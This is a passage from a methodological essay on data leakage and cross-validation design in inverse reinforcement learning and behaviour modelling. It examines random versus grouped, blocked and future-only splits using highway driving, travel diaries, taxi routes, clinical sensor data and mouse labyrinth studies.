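| Constant velocity | – | 4.986 |

The two simpler models produce one trajectory each, while the IRL rewards are scored on the best of three, so IRL's advantage in the lower half of the table is inflated by an unknown amount.

Huang and colleagues call the learned rewards robust because the error rises only slightly from training to test. The error for the personal rewards rises by 0.49 metres, or 31%, which is more than one would expect when the test windows so nearly repeat the training windows. Huang and colleagues don't explain this rise. They also judge the personal rewards more robust than the general one because their test error is lower and varies less between vehicles. The error for the general reward rises slightly less, by 0.45 metres or 20%, but the two rises are hard to compare because the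 general reward's training windows come mostly from different vehicles than its test windows.

The split shows that a driver's weights don't depend much on which of the overlapping windows went into the fit. It would be close to the right test for filling gaps in the recording. It can also expose some mistakes. For example, when the researchers stopped other vehicles from reacting to the candidates, the personal training error improved to 1.533 metres but the test error worsened to 2.145 metres.

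The paper's more ambitious goal is to learn a driver's reward offline and build it into the planner of an automated car, so that the car drives as its owner would. For that use, the unbiasedness condition requires the fitted windows to be no more informative about the test windows than about the owner's later drives, but they are almost certainly far more informative about the test windows.

The same problem affects the comparison between personal and general rewards. Personal rewards have an advantage of 0.62 metres (p < 0.001 in a t-test across the 100 vehicles). But each personal reward was learned from the same driver in the same minute of traffic, whereas for at least 80 of the 100 test vehicles the general reward was learned without data from that driver or, in most cases, from the traffic around that driver's position. People drive differently, so part of the advantage is probably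 real. The small p-value doesn't show how much, because it measures how consistent the advantage is across vehicles, and either driver differences or the overlap in data would produce a consistent advantage.

Another experiment in the paper gives inconclusive evidence on this. In the main test, the simulator uses the surrounding vehicles' recorded movements over the next five seconds, which a car planning ahead would not have. This is a separate form of leakage that no choice of windows would remove. Huang and colleagues replaced those movements with forecasts from simple driving models and kept the fitted weights. The personal error rose to 2.316 metres and the general error rose less, to 2.722, which cut the personal advantage to 0.41 metres. That would make sense if the personal weights were partly tuned to the traffic of their own minute. But when the researchers refitted both kinds of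 reward using forecasts, the personal error was 2.354 metres and the general error 3.158, and the advantage grew to 0.80 metres.

### Can eight weights memorise a drive?

One defence of the random split is that a linear reward can exploit very little leakage between training and test windows. The same eight weights apply in every window, so raising the probability of one recorded plan changes the probabilities in all the others. The errand-learning model could look up which trip a turn belonged to, and Li's model could find a neighbouring point and copy its outcome, but a linear reward can do neither. The penalty on large weights limits it further. I think this defence is largely right about memorising individual moments, and the evidence from travel diaries supports it.

 

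A model with eight weights can still fit the circumstances of one minute. Suppose changing lanes would gain a driver 2 metres per second, and the driver usually values speed at 0.5 per metre per second, so the log-odds of changing are 1. Today the driver is late and values speed at 1, which makes the log-odds 2. Fitting the model to any random selection of today's windows will give a weight near 1, which will also fit the remaining windows. On an ordinary day, that weight gives a lane change a probability of 0.88 instead of the true 0.73, and the average log loss is 0.08 nats per decision higher than with the right weight.

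Traffic conditions can distort the fitted reward even when the driver's preferences stay the same. In one of the paper's illustrated cases, a driver stays in lane although the lane to the left is faster. Under the fitted reward, this is explained by a strong preference for a comfortable ride, and staying in lane has a probability of 88%. The driver may indeed dislike acceleration, but if the features describe gaps only crudely, a driver who found no good gap all minute would have left a similar record. Test windows from the same minute would then support the wrong explanation just as well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their features are incomplete and that real drivers' weights may change over time.

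### Blocks and buffers

The simplest improvement is to hold out neighbouring windows together. If the analyst numbers the 50 windows in order and cuts them into five contiguous blocks of ten, the third block contains windows 21 to 30. When that block is held out, window 21 still overlaps four fitted windows, 17 to 20, and window 24 overlaps one. Only windows 25 and 26 share no time with the fitted data, so the other eight test windows are still contaminated.

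A *buffer* removes the rest of the overlap by leaving the data next to the test block out of both fitting and testing. Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced the idea in 1994 as *h-block* cross-validation, which tests one observation at a time and drops the $h$ observations on each side of it. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) notes that their method also adds a corrective term to the score. Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, extended it to *hv-block* cross-validation, which tests a whole block. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, sets out the procedure:

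1. Choose a central observation $i$ and test it together with the $v$ observations on each side, $2v+1$ in all.
2. Drop the next $h$ observations on each side, or as many as exist near the ends of the series.
3. Fit the model to everything that remains and score the test block.
4. Repeat for every $i$ that has $v$ neighbours on both sides, and average the $n-2v$ scores.

With the windows as observations, $h = 4$ is enough to remove all shared time on the 60-second pass. The last fitted window before the test block then ends 0.6 seconds before the block begins. That gap is very short for driving, where a lane change takes several seconds. Dropping eight windows on each side widens the gap to 5.1 seconds.

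| Scheme for the 60-second pass | Tested | Dropped | Fitted | Test windows that overlap fitted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 15 | 0 | 35 | Almost certainly all |
| Middle block of ten | 10 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Same block, h = 4 | 10 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Same block, h = 8 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| Single interior window, h = 4 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 0 |

The literature gives no firm rule for the buffer width $h$. Zheng reports that Burman and colleagues require $h$ to be a fixed proportion of the series, while other early work lets that proportion shrink to zero as the series grows. For driving, a better guide is how long the factors missing from the state last. A five-second buffer would cover most single manoeuvres, but a slow lorry could stay ahead for the entire drive, and a buffer long enough to exclude it would leave no training data.

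Racine proposed testing whole blocks to improve model selection. As the data grow, h-block cross-validation does not converge on the smallest correct model and tends to choose larger ones. Racine claims that if the test block becomes much larger than the training set, the procedure picks the model with the best predictive ability with probability approaching one. Zheng found a gap in this argument. It relies on an existing proof for designs that test every pair of observations equally often, which hv-block does not do. With $v = 2$, it tests the first observation once and most of the others five times. In 2019 Zheng therefore considered the theoretical question open, although Racine's simulations favoured the method. Making the test block much larger than the training set would be hard on the highway pass anyway, because with $h = 4$ a test block of 23 windows would leave only 19 for fitting.

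Computation is less of an obstacle here than in most IRL. Huang and colleagues needed about 18 minutes to fit a reward to 35 windows. Sampling and evaluating the candidates took about 30 seconds per window, or about 17.5 minutes for all 35, so this step seems to account for nearly all the time. The candidates do not depend on the weights, so an analyst could generate them once and reuse them in every fold.

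Burman and Nolan (1992) argue in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions* that cross-validation works without these precautions for some dependent data, including one-step prediction of a stationary Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The highway data fit that case poorly because the predictions extend five seconds ahead, the windows overlap, and, according to Huang and colleagues, drivers' actions are governed by hidden intentions that positions and speeds do not reveal.

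### Testing only on the future

Blocks with buffers still let the end of the drive help to predict its middle. *Leave-future-out* testing forbids this. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, choose a minimum history of $L$ observations, fit the model to the first $L$, and score its prediction of the next $M$. They then add one observation to the history and repeat until the series runs out. The total score for $N$ observations is

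$$\sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \log p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M} \mid y_1,\dots,y_i)$$

When windows overlap, the scheme also needs a gap between the training windows and the test window. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) includes such a gap in its version of the scheme. On the 60-second pass, an analyst could fit a model to the 23 windows that end within the first 30 seconds, skip the next four and score window 28. The next fit would use 24 windows and score window 29, and the last would use 45 and score window 50. This gives 23 test scores, each from a model fitted only to earlier driving that doesn't overlap the test window.

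That matches another application the paper proposes, in which an automated car watches a nearby driver for half a minute and then has to predict what the driver will do next. It is also safer if behaviour drifts during the pass. For series whose statistical properties change over time, *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* says the only reasonable approach in general is to fit on the first part and test on the rest.

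Requiring all training data to precede the test data limits how much of the series can be used. Li proves that, under this requirement, the share of the series in the smallest training set and the share that the tests cover cannot add up to more than one. In the highway example they add up to 0.92, because the first fit uses 23 of the 50 windows, the tests cover another 23, and the four in the gap count towards neither share. Li also points out that small training sets favour simple models, because complex ones need more data to reach their best performance. On a single pass, this would put the personal rewards, which have to be learned from half a minute of data, at a disadvantage to a general reward that can be learned from many other vehicles.

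Bürkner and colleagues advise scoring several series separately if they are independent, but jointly at each point in time if they are not. Two cars in adjacent lanes are not independent. Fitting a general reward to one car's whole pass uses information about how the traffic around the other developed, so the cut between past and future should fall at the same clock time for every vehicle.

With a single recording per driver, the trajectory, the session and the demonstrator are the same unit, so no split can distinguish a lasting preference from the effects of a mood or a crowded road. The researchers could partially check for the effect of traffic by fitting a reward to the vehicle immediately behind, which had a different driver but met much the same traffic. If that reward predicted the first driver's later windows about as well as the first driver's own reward did, traffic would explain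 most of the personal advantage. They would still need another recording of the first driver, made a week later, to test whether the weights describe that person over time.

### Choosing a discount factor from random timesteps

Researchers can also use randomly held-out timesteps to choose a setting. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use them to select the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. They split state-action pairs 80/20, draw 20 candidate factors between 0 and the true value of 0.99, and fit a reward with each. They keep the factor whose policy chooses the fewest wrong actions on the held-out 20%. The selected factors were below the true one, and their policies made almost as few errors across all states as those of an oracle that could check every state.

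The demonstrations came from a simulated expert in small grid worlds who always takes the same optimal action in a given state, so no errand or mood can leak between training and validation data. But states can recur. If an analyst drew 100 pairs at random from a grid of 100 states, about 55% of the validation pairs would repeat a state from the training data, and a policy could get those right by memorising them. The oracle comparison also covers unseen states, and suggests that such repeats did little harm in these tasks.

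Xu and colleagues prove that a higher discount factor enlarges the set of policies that some reward could make optimal, from a single policy at zero to an enormous number near one. The factor therefore controls model complexity, much as a penalty on the weights does. Positive autocorrelation makes overfitted models look better than they are, so validating on random timesteps from a human drive would probably favour too high a factor, and the analyst would have no oracle to reveal the mistake.

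## Splitting by trip: repeated journeys in travel diaries

Holding out whole trips removes the overlap between neighbouring moments of one drive, but people repeat journeys. Travel surveys show how often, because participants keep a diary of every trip they make over one or more days. Researchers use these diaries to model mode choice, meaning whether someone walks, cycles, drives or takes public transport. Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers*, took data from three published mode choice studies, counted the held-out trips that had a match in the data used to fit the models, and refitted them using grouped splits.

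### Mode choice as a one-step reward

The usual model of mode choice is a logit model, which gives each mode a utility, typically a weighted sum of features such as travel time and cost. It converts the utilities into probabilities with the formula that Huang and colleagues applied to five-second plans, so the utility is a one-step reward. Logistic regression, the linear model in Hillel's comparisons, has this form. Boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many decision trees, also give each mode a score. The same formula can convert these scores into probabilities, in which case the score is a nonlinear one-step reward.

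A one-step reward ignores how a choice affects later ones. Suppose driving has a reward of −1 per trip and the bus −2, and someone travels to work and back. The logit model treats the two trips as separate choices, each with a 0.731 probability of driving. The probability that both trips use the same mode is then 0.731² + 0.269², or about 0.61. A sequential model can include the car's location. If commuters who drive to work must bring the car home, and those who take the bus have no car for the return, then in the morning $Q$ is −2 for driving and −4 for the bus. The probability of driving rises to 0.881, and the two trips always use the same mode.

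Tran and colleagues describe models of daily schedules whose state includes earlier commitments of this kind. Mode-choice models usually leave them out, so some of the dependence between one person's trips comes from dynamics missing from the model. As with the errands, a model that included the car's location could legitimately use it on new trips.

### Return, repeated and shared trips

Hillel counts three kinds of matching trip:

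- A *return trip* reverses another trip by the same person, from y to x instead of from x to y. The two need not belong to the same outing.
- A *repeated trip* has the same person, origin and destination as another trip.
- A *shared trip* is one that two or more members of a household make together, with the same origin, destination and departure time.

The longest of the three diaries, Mobidrive, covers six weeks and contains 52,265 trips by 361 people in 162 households. Of these trips, 91.7% have at least one match with the same mode, and a set of matching trips contains 11.3 trips on average. The figure is 71.9% even in London's one-day diary, largely because about 95% of return trips use the same mode as the outward trip.

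To see how many of these matches a random split would separate, Hillel drew a random 10% of trips as a test fold, as in ten-fold cross-validation, and counted how many of them had a match with the same mode among the other 90%. The table shows averages over 10,000 draws and the results for a 30% test set.

| Diary | Period | 10% held out | 30% held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobidrive | Six weeks | 95.6% | 94.1% |
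| Dutch survey, original | Six days | 65.3% | 53.5% |
| Dutch survey, rebalanced | Six days | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| London | One day | 67.5% | 57.9% |

A test trip is more likely to have a match in the training data when the test fold is smaller. If a trip's only match is the journey home, that journey has a 90% chance of being in the training data when the analyst holds out 10% of trips, and a 70% chance when the analyst holds out 30%. Analysts often prefer ten folds because each fit uses more of the data, but using more folds makes the leakage worse when they split by trip.

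The Dutch counts are less certain than the others. The public file has no person identifiers or locations, so Hillel reconstructed people from their postcode area and personal details, and matched their trips by straight-line distance to the nearest 100 metres. This method would count two different journeys of the same length as a match, and it could not find trips that household members shared. Mistaking two similar people for one does little harm to a grouped split, because it only keeps both people's trips on the same side.

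Splitting by trip was the norm in mode choice prediction. *A new framework for assessing classification algorithms for mode choice prediction* (Hillel, Bierlaire and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 63 studies, 35 of which used hierarchical data, such as several trips per person. All 35 split the data by trip.

### Refitting the models with grouped splits

The original Mobidrive and Dutch studies measured accuracy, the share of trips for which the model's top prediction was correct, and Hillel used the same measure when repeating them. The grouped splits kept each household's trips together in Mobidrive and each person's trips together in the Dutch data.

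| Model | Mobidrive, by trip | Mobidrive, grouped | Dutch, by trip | Dutch, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.671 | 0.639 | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.663 | 0.914 | 0.583 |
| Boosted trees | 0.754 | 0.619 | 0.814 | 0.614 |
| Support vector machine | 0.734 | 0.534 | 0.799 | 0.452 |
| Neural network | – | – | 0.613 | 0.609 |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and in these refits each tree could keep dividing the data until every branch ended in trips of a single mode. The forest is therefore very accurate on journeys that also appear in the fitted data. When Hillel used a grouped split, its lead over logistic regression on the Dutch data shrank from 34 percentage points to less than one. The support vector machine, which classifies a trip by its similarity to trips in the fitted data, fell from well above logistic regression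 to well below it in both datasets after grouping.

Both studies had problems besides leakage from matching trips. The Mobidrive models used each trip's recorded duration and cost, which depend on the mode and are unknown before the trip. A grouped split does not fix this. Without those features, the grouped accuracy fell further, to 0.611 for the random forest and 0.582 for logistic regression.

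In the Dutch study, the researchers had rebalanced the data so that all four modes were equally common. They drew public-transport trips repeatedly, turning 9,300 trips into 57,652 records, or about six copies of each. With five or ten random folds, more than 99% of the held-out public-transport records would have an exact copy in the fitted data. The drop from 0.914 to 0.583 therefore reflects memorised duplicates as well as memorised habits. A trip-wise split of the original data would help to separate the two effects, but Hillel reports only grouped results for that data, in which the random forest scored 0.687 and logistic regression 0.659. Both scores are higher than on the rebalanced data mainly because car trips are so common that guessing "car" is often right.

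### Tuning on familiar trips

The London experiment shows that a trip-wise split can also make the final model worse. Hillel chose settings for boosted trees and logistic regression by ten-fold cross-validation on two years of the survey, once with the folds split by trip and once with them split by household. Hillel then refitted each chosen model to all two years of data and tested it on the following year, so the two versions of each model differed only in their settings. The scores are log-likelihoods in nats per trip, and uniform choice among the four modes would score −1.386.

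| Model | Tuning split | Cross-validation | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | By trip | −0.467 | −0.730 |
| Boosted trees | By household | −0.634 | −0.651 |
| Logistic regression | By trip | −0.676 | −0.693 |
| Logistic regression | By household | −0.679 | −0.693 |

The trip-wise search chose 2,547 trees of up to 13 levels, compared with 1,446 trees of up to 6 levels for the household search. Each level is a yes-or-no question about the trip, so a tree can sort trips into at most 64 groups with 6 levels and 8,192 with 13. The trip-wise search also set the minimum weight of data in a group to 1, compared with 26 for the household search. With about 55,000 trips in the fitted data, these settings let a tree form groups that contain little more than one household's journeys. Such small groups improve predictions when the matching journey is in the test fold but make them worse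 when the household is new.

On the later year, both versions of the boosted trees predicted the right mode about 75% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't show the harm from tuning by trip. The version tuned by trip had a worse log-likelihood, probably because it was overconfident when it was wrong.

The ranking of the models also changes. In trip-wise cross-validation, boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.21 nats per trip, but on the later year the same trees trailed it by 0.04. Trees tuned with a household-wise split led by 0.04 or 0.05 nats in both tests. Boosted trees were therefore better, but only with settings that the trip-wise search did not choose, and by about a fifth of the margin that the trip-wise split suggested.

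### Linear and neural rewards

None of Hillel's models plans ahead, so applying these results to IRL is an inference. If researchers compare a neural reward with a linear one on randomly held-out trips, the neural reward will probably gain more from any repeated journeys, and tuning on the same split will tend to make it too flexible. The split could then explain some or all of any reported advantage for the neural reward.

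The size of the effect must depend on what the network can memorise. The neural network in the Dutch data had a single layer of 48 hidden units and a penalty on large weights, and its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points under the grouped split. The logistic regression in Mobidrive lost 3.2 points, so a linear model can also be affected.

Route-choice models can be much more flexible than that small network. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) learns a reward from taxi trips in part of Shanghai, on a network of 712 road links. A neural network computes the reward from features of the current road, the roads it leads to and the trip's destination. The same road can therefore have a different reward for each destination, so the model could memorise the popular route to a particular place. A linear reward on road type and travel time can't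 vary by destination in this way.

Holding out destinations tests for this directly, and Tran and colleagues report that the Shanghai study did so. Such a test would not show whether a model had memorised particular drivers' habits. In preliminary experiments, the Shanghai researchers also found that drivers took the shortest path on about 80% of trips under 15 links, and that the models they compared performed similarly on those trips. A flexible reward has less to memorise when most drivers take the shortest path, so any leakage would probably matter more on longer trips.

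### Taxi trips in route-choice IRL

IRL studies of route choice commonly divide taxi trips between fitting and testing. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the approach that most later work builds on, using 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) used a smaller set of taxi trips, and Snoswell and colleagues used trips from 442 taxis in Porto.

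| Study | Trips used | Fitted | Tested | Measures on test trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues | About 9,250 | 20% | 80% | Route match, log probability |
| Mai and colleagues | 1,832 | 80% | 20% | Route match, log probability |
| Snoswell and colleagues | 19,359 | 70% | 30% | Route match, feature distance |

None of the three papers mentions keeping all of a driver's or taxi's trips in the same set, or doing so for trips with the same origin and destination. They also don't describe how trips were assigned to the two sets. If Ziebart and colleagues drew trips at random, each driver contributed an average of about 74 trips to the training set and 296 to the test set.

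Their scores are not necessarily inflated. Nobody has published a count of matching trips for these datasets, and the figures from travel diaries may not apply to them. Passengers choose a taxi's destination, so a taxi driver has less of a routine than a commuter, although trips to stations and airports must recur. The models also have little capacity to memorise. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one collective reward for all 25 drivers, using 22 features of roads and turns and no driver identifiers. They also fitted on only 20% of the trips, an unusual choice that would reduce overlap further. If a test trip had a single match in the dataset, that match would be in the fitted data only a fifth of the time.

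It is unclear even whether their log probabilities were computed on withheld paths. The maximum entropy model averaged −6.85 per path, and an older model, which judges each action by the best route that could follow it, averaged −7.91. These are scores on withheld paths according to the table's caption, but on training paths according to the text.

Mai and colleagues compared the standard maximum entropy model with a more flexible one that also learns how overlap between routes affects drivers' choices. The flexible model raised the total log probability of the test trips from −566.4 to −523.4, a gain of about 0.12 nats per trip, compared with about 0.06 on the training trips. Memorising routes would normally produce a larger gain on the training trips, so these results show no sign of it. The flexible model also adds only three features, which makes memorising unlikely. But with about 370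 test trips and no error bars, the difference between the two gains could be noise.

An analyst could settle the question for any of these datasets with little work. The first step is to compute Hillel's overlap count, which requires no model, only a taxi identifier and the two ends of each trip. Matching the ends by zone, as Hillel did for Mobidrive, is better than matching them by road segment, because two trips to the same station may end on different segments. If the overlap is large, the next step is to refit the model with whole taxis held out, and separately with whole origin–destination pairs held out. Several drivers may share a taxi, and one driver may use several, so holding out taxis does not guarantee that the test drivers are new. Test trips with new origin–destination pairs may also follow roads seen in training, since routes between different places can share most of their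 length.

Snoswell and colleagues needed about 8 hours to train each model on the Porto data and about 60 hours to evaluate it on the training and test sets. Such long run times are a reason to avoid many folds but not grouping, because one grouped split would have taken about as long as the split they used.

### A dispute over new and known people

Medical researchers have argued over the same choice. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compare *record-wise* splits, which assign measurements at random, with *subject-wise* splits, which keep each person's measurements together. They argue that a tool for diagnosing new patients needs to be tested with a subject-wise split.

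Their example has two healthy people who walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second and two people with Parkinson's disease who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person has ten measurements and the split is record-wise, a model can identify each person by their speed and get every diagnosis right. If the person being diagnosed is not in the training data, the model misdiagnoses the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%.

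Saeb and colleagues then used phone-sensor data from 30 people to train random forests to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Record-wise error was about 2%, regardless of how many people they included. Subject-wise error was 27% with two people and two folds, 9% with 30 people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. The models with 27% error were each trained on one person, so that figure partly reflects a lack of data. Each record covered only 2.56 seconds, so a record-wise split puts other moments of the same activity in the training data. Some of the gap between record-wise and subject-wise error may come from those moments rather than from the models recognising people.

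A simulation let them compare both estimates with the true error. They generated each measurement as

$$x_{ijk} = 0.5\,h_i + b\,p_{ik} + c\,q_{ijk} + 0.1\,m_k$$

where $x_{ijk}$ is feature $k$ in record $j$ of person $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The terms $p$, $q$ and $m$ are standard normal draws for differences between people, differences between one person's records, and a shift common to everyone. There were ten features, 100 records per person and between 4 and 32 people, and $b$ and $c$ each ranged from 0 to 2.

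With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, even the best possible classifier would misdiagnose about 24% of records from new people, because the differences between people obscure the effect of the disease. Those differences also make people easy to tell apart. Two people's average measurements typically differ by about nine standard deviations of record-to-record noise, so a classifier that has seen everyone can identify the person almost perfectly and look up the diagnosis. In the simulation, raising $b$ with few people sharply increased the subject-wise error but left the record-wise error almost unchanged. Subject-wise error stayed closer to the error on ten newly simulated people. The gap between subject-wise and record-wise error narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise.

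Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used wearable sensors or phones for clinical prediction, 28 of which had split their data record-wise. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise papers and 13% for subject-wise ones. These papers studied different diseases with different data, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the split alone.

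*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of two reviewers of Saeb et al.'s paper, with a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Little objects that subject-wise splitting is not always valid. If each record is an independent draw from a mixture of people, each with their own distribution of measurements, a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution. Holding out a person makes the distributions differ, and the model may underfit because the training set lacks part of the pattern it needs. In support, Little cites speech data from people with Parkinson's disease, in which measurements differed greatly between people but had a serial correlation of only 0.06 within each person.

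I think this argument applies to a different question from the one Saeb and colleagues asked. In Little's mixture, future records come from people already in the data, and for that use Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition does favour a random split. But a new patient has a personal offset that the fitted data contain no information about. The low serial correlation isn't evidence against such an offset, because a correlation within one person measures variation around that person's own average, which removes whatever their records have in common. The same speech data show large differences between people, as one would expect if personal offsets were strong.

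Little's worry about underfitting is stronger when there are few people. The final model will learn from everyone, including those each fold left out, so subject-wise error can overestimate the final model's error. The simulation did not test this, because it measured the true error of the same classifiers, trained on only half the people. Little also points out that a subject-wise split leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age and still do well on held-out people. Little suggests running both splits and treating a large discrepancy as a sign that the model may be using identity.

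Varoquaux, the other reviewer, wrote that "the intended usage should dictate the cross-validation setting". That means holding out people if the model will diagnose new patients, but keeping the person in the fitted data and holding out later measurements if it will forecast the course of a known patient's disease. Varoquaux also advises against leaving out one person at a time, because very small test sets give unreliable estimates, and recommends repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data.

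In their reply, Saeb and colleagues accept that forecasting for a known patient requires that patient's own data, but note that a record-wise split is still wrong because it uses later records to predict earlier ones. The same applies to a travel app that predicts how its existing users will travel. Holding out whole users would be too strict, since last week's commute is fair evidence about tomorrow's. But a random split of trips would let the model use someone's drive home to infer how they had travelled to work that morning.

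## Splitting by session: long recordings cut into short trajectories

An analyst can cut a long recording into many trajectories and split those at random, as if each were a separate trip. The best-documented examples come from mice rather than human demonstrators. Several research groups have fitted rewards to the same public mouse recordings after preparing the data in different ways, which makes the effect of the preparation easier to see.

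### Ten mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) let mice move freely in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others had free access to water beforehand and no water port. Each mouse spent one night in the labyrinth, so splitting by session is the same as splitting by mouse. Each group has ten independent recordings, no matter how many trajectories an analyst cuts from them.

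Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, treated each excursion from the home cage as a trajectory. The mice each made more than 100 excursions and varied a lot, so they used a clustering algorithm to find excursions with similar paths. They kept 200 from the thirsty mice, less than a fifth of the total, and 207 from the other mice. The clustering also removed roughly the first 25 excursions of each mouse, which suited the researchers because they did not want to study learning. They fitted the reward to 80% of the remaining excursions and held out 20%.

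Their reward changes over time:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each goal map $u_k$ gives every position in the labyrinth a reward, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight on that map at time $t$. Ashwood and colleagues cite fatigue, satiation and curiosity as reasons for letting the weights change over time. But $t$ counts seconds from the start of an excursion, and every excursion has the same sequence of weights. For the thirsty mice, home becomes more rewarding than water after about six seconds. The model therefore describes how the weights change during a typical trip to the water port, and cannot represent a mouse that is thirstier at the start of the night than at the end.

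Clustering came before the split, so the held-out excursions were already known to resemble the fitted ones. Because this filter compares whole paths, it cannot be applied to a new excursion until that excursion is over. The held-out score therefore measures how well the reward predicts typical excursions, and is little evidence of how well it predicts the four fifths that the clustering discarded.

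*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept far more of the behaviour, cutting the thirsty mice's sequences of visited positions into 238 segments of 500 steps. Its model, SWIRL, assumes that a mouse switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward. SWIRL recovered three modes, which the paper calls water, home and explore. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) used the same segments for its model, PRISM, in which a small neural network infers the current mode from the steps so far.

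| | Clustered excursions | Cut segments |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories from thirsty mice | 200 | 238 |
| Steps in each | About 20 | 500 |
| Total steps | About 4,000 | 119,000 |
| Early behaviour | Mostly removed | No removal described |
| Held out | 20% | 20%, or each of five folds in turn |

Scores from the two preparations are not comparable. Ashwood and colleagues record a step every second, count staying put as an action, and report scores in bits per decision (one bit is 0.693 nats). Every action in SWIRL is a move between positions.

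Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, used SWIRL's segmentation to sort the recorded behaviour into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, then fitted a reward to each. This segmentation is reasonable for describing what the mice did, but it would be a poor basis for a held-out likelihood because a label such as "water-seeking" partly depends on where the mouse went next.

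### Neighbouring segments from one night

Ke and colleagues fitted SWIRL to 80% of the segments and tested it on the rest, while Sheng and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. Neither description mentions keeping a mouse's segments together, so neighbours from the same night could fall on both sides of the split. If the assignment was random, they almost certainly did. With 48 of the 238 segments in the test set, the chance that both neighbours of an interior test segment are also test segments is

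$$\frac{47}{237} \times \frac{46}{236} \approx 0.04$$

so about 96% of such segments have a neighbour in the fitted data. An average mouse contributes 24 segments, of which about 19 would be fitted and 5 tested.

This is much milder than the overlap in the highway study, because the segments share no timesteps. If a mouse keeps the same goal for 20 steps on either side of each cut, only 40 of a segment's 500 steps share a goal with a neighbouring segment. A buffer could remove those steps, but not longer-lasting influences such as the mouse's thirst, tiredness and favourite routes. These could easily last longer than a whole segment, which averages about 18 minutes if the segments cover the full seven hours.

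PRISM with three modes scored −0.638 on the fitted segments and −0.646 on the held-out ones. The small gap suggests that the model did not memorise individual segments. It can't show whether the model learned the habits of these ten mice, since learning them would raise both scores equally.

Ke and colleagues found that letting the reward depend on the previous position as well as the current one improved the held-out score, and that using the last three or four positions improved it further. They suggest that mice in a partly unknown maze rely on a longer history, but individual habits could produce the same result. If each mouse has a favourite circuit, the last four positions would often show which circuit the mouse is on, and a model fitted to the same mouse's movements from earlier that night could predict the next turn. The extra history would then raise the score even if no mouse used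 it to decide. Holding out whole mice would help to separate the two explanations, because the fitted data would not include a new mouse's private circuit.

### PRISM and SWIRL

Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. Both models had access to other segments from the test mice, so habits shared across a mouse's segments could have raised both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

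A more serious concern is that PRISM's network receives the current action as an input. SWIRL's score is a proper prediction because it weights the modes at each step by their probability given the earlier steps. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for their test score. If it uses the network's mode weights in the same way, the model receives each action before predicting it.

For example, suppose one mode gives a left turn a probability of 0.9 and another gives a right turn 0.9. A network that receives the recorded turn as input can put all its weight on the mode that favors that turn. The recorded action then gets a "probability" of 0.9 whether it is left or right, although the two add up to 1.8. A fair prediction that weighted both modes equally would give each turn 0.5, so the score would be −0.69 instead of −0.11.

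No choice of split would correct this, because the leak occurs within a single timestep. In the labyrinth experiment, Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes in the network's weights, which would limit the effect. Still, the score rose from −0.871 with one mode, where the network has no influence, to −0.646 with three and −0.521 with six. Some of that rise probably reflects real goal-switching, but a leak would also grow with the number of modes. Recomputing the score with the network's input cut off one action earlier would show how much of the rise comes from the leak.

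The 119,000 decisions come from only ten nights, so even if the score is clean, researchers should report the difference between the models for each mouse.

### Choosing a model on the test set

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, fitted another switching model to the clustered excursions. Their algorithm can get stuck in a local optimum, so they ran it ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the highest log-likelihood on the test set.

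That biases the reported score upwards, as in the earlier example of ten candidate settings, but by less. The errors there were independent, whereas Zhu and colleagues scored all ten runs on the same 40 excursions, so an easy test set helps them all and gives none an advantage. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.03 nats, any two have a correlation of 0.9, and the runs are equally good. The part of the error that differs between runs then has a standard deviation of

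$$0.03 \times \sqrt{1-0.9} = 0.0095$$

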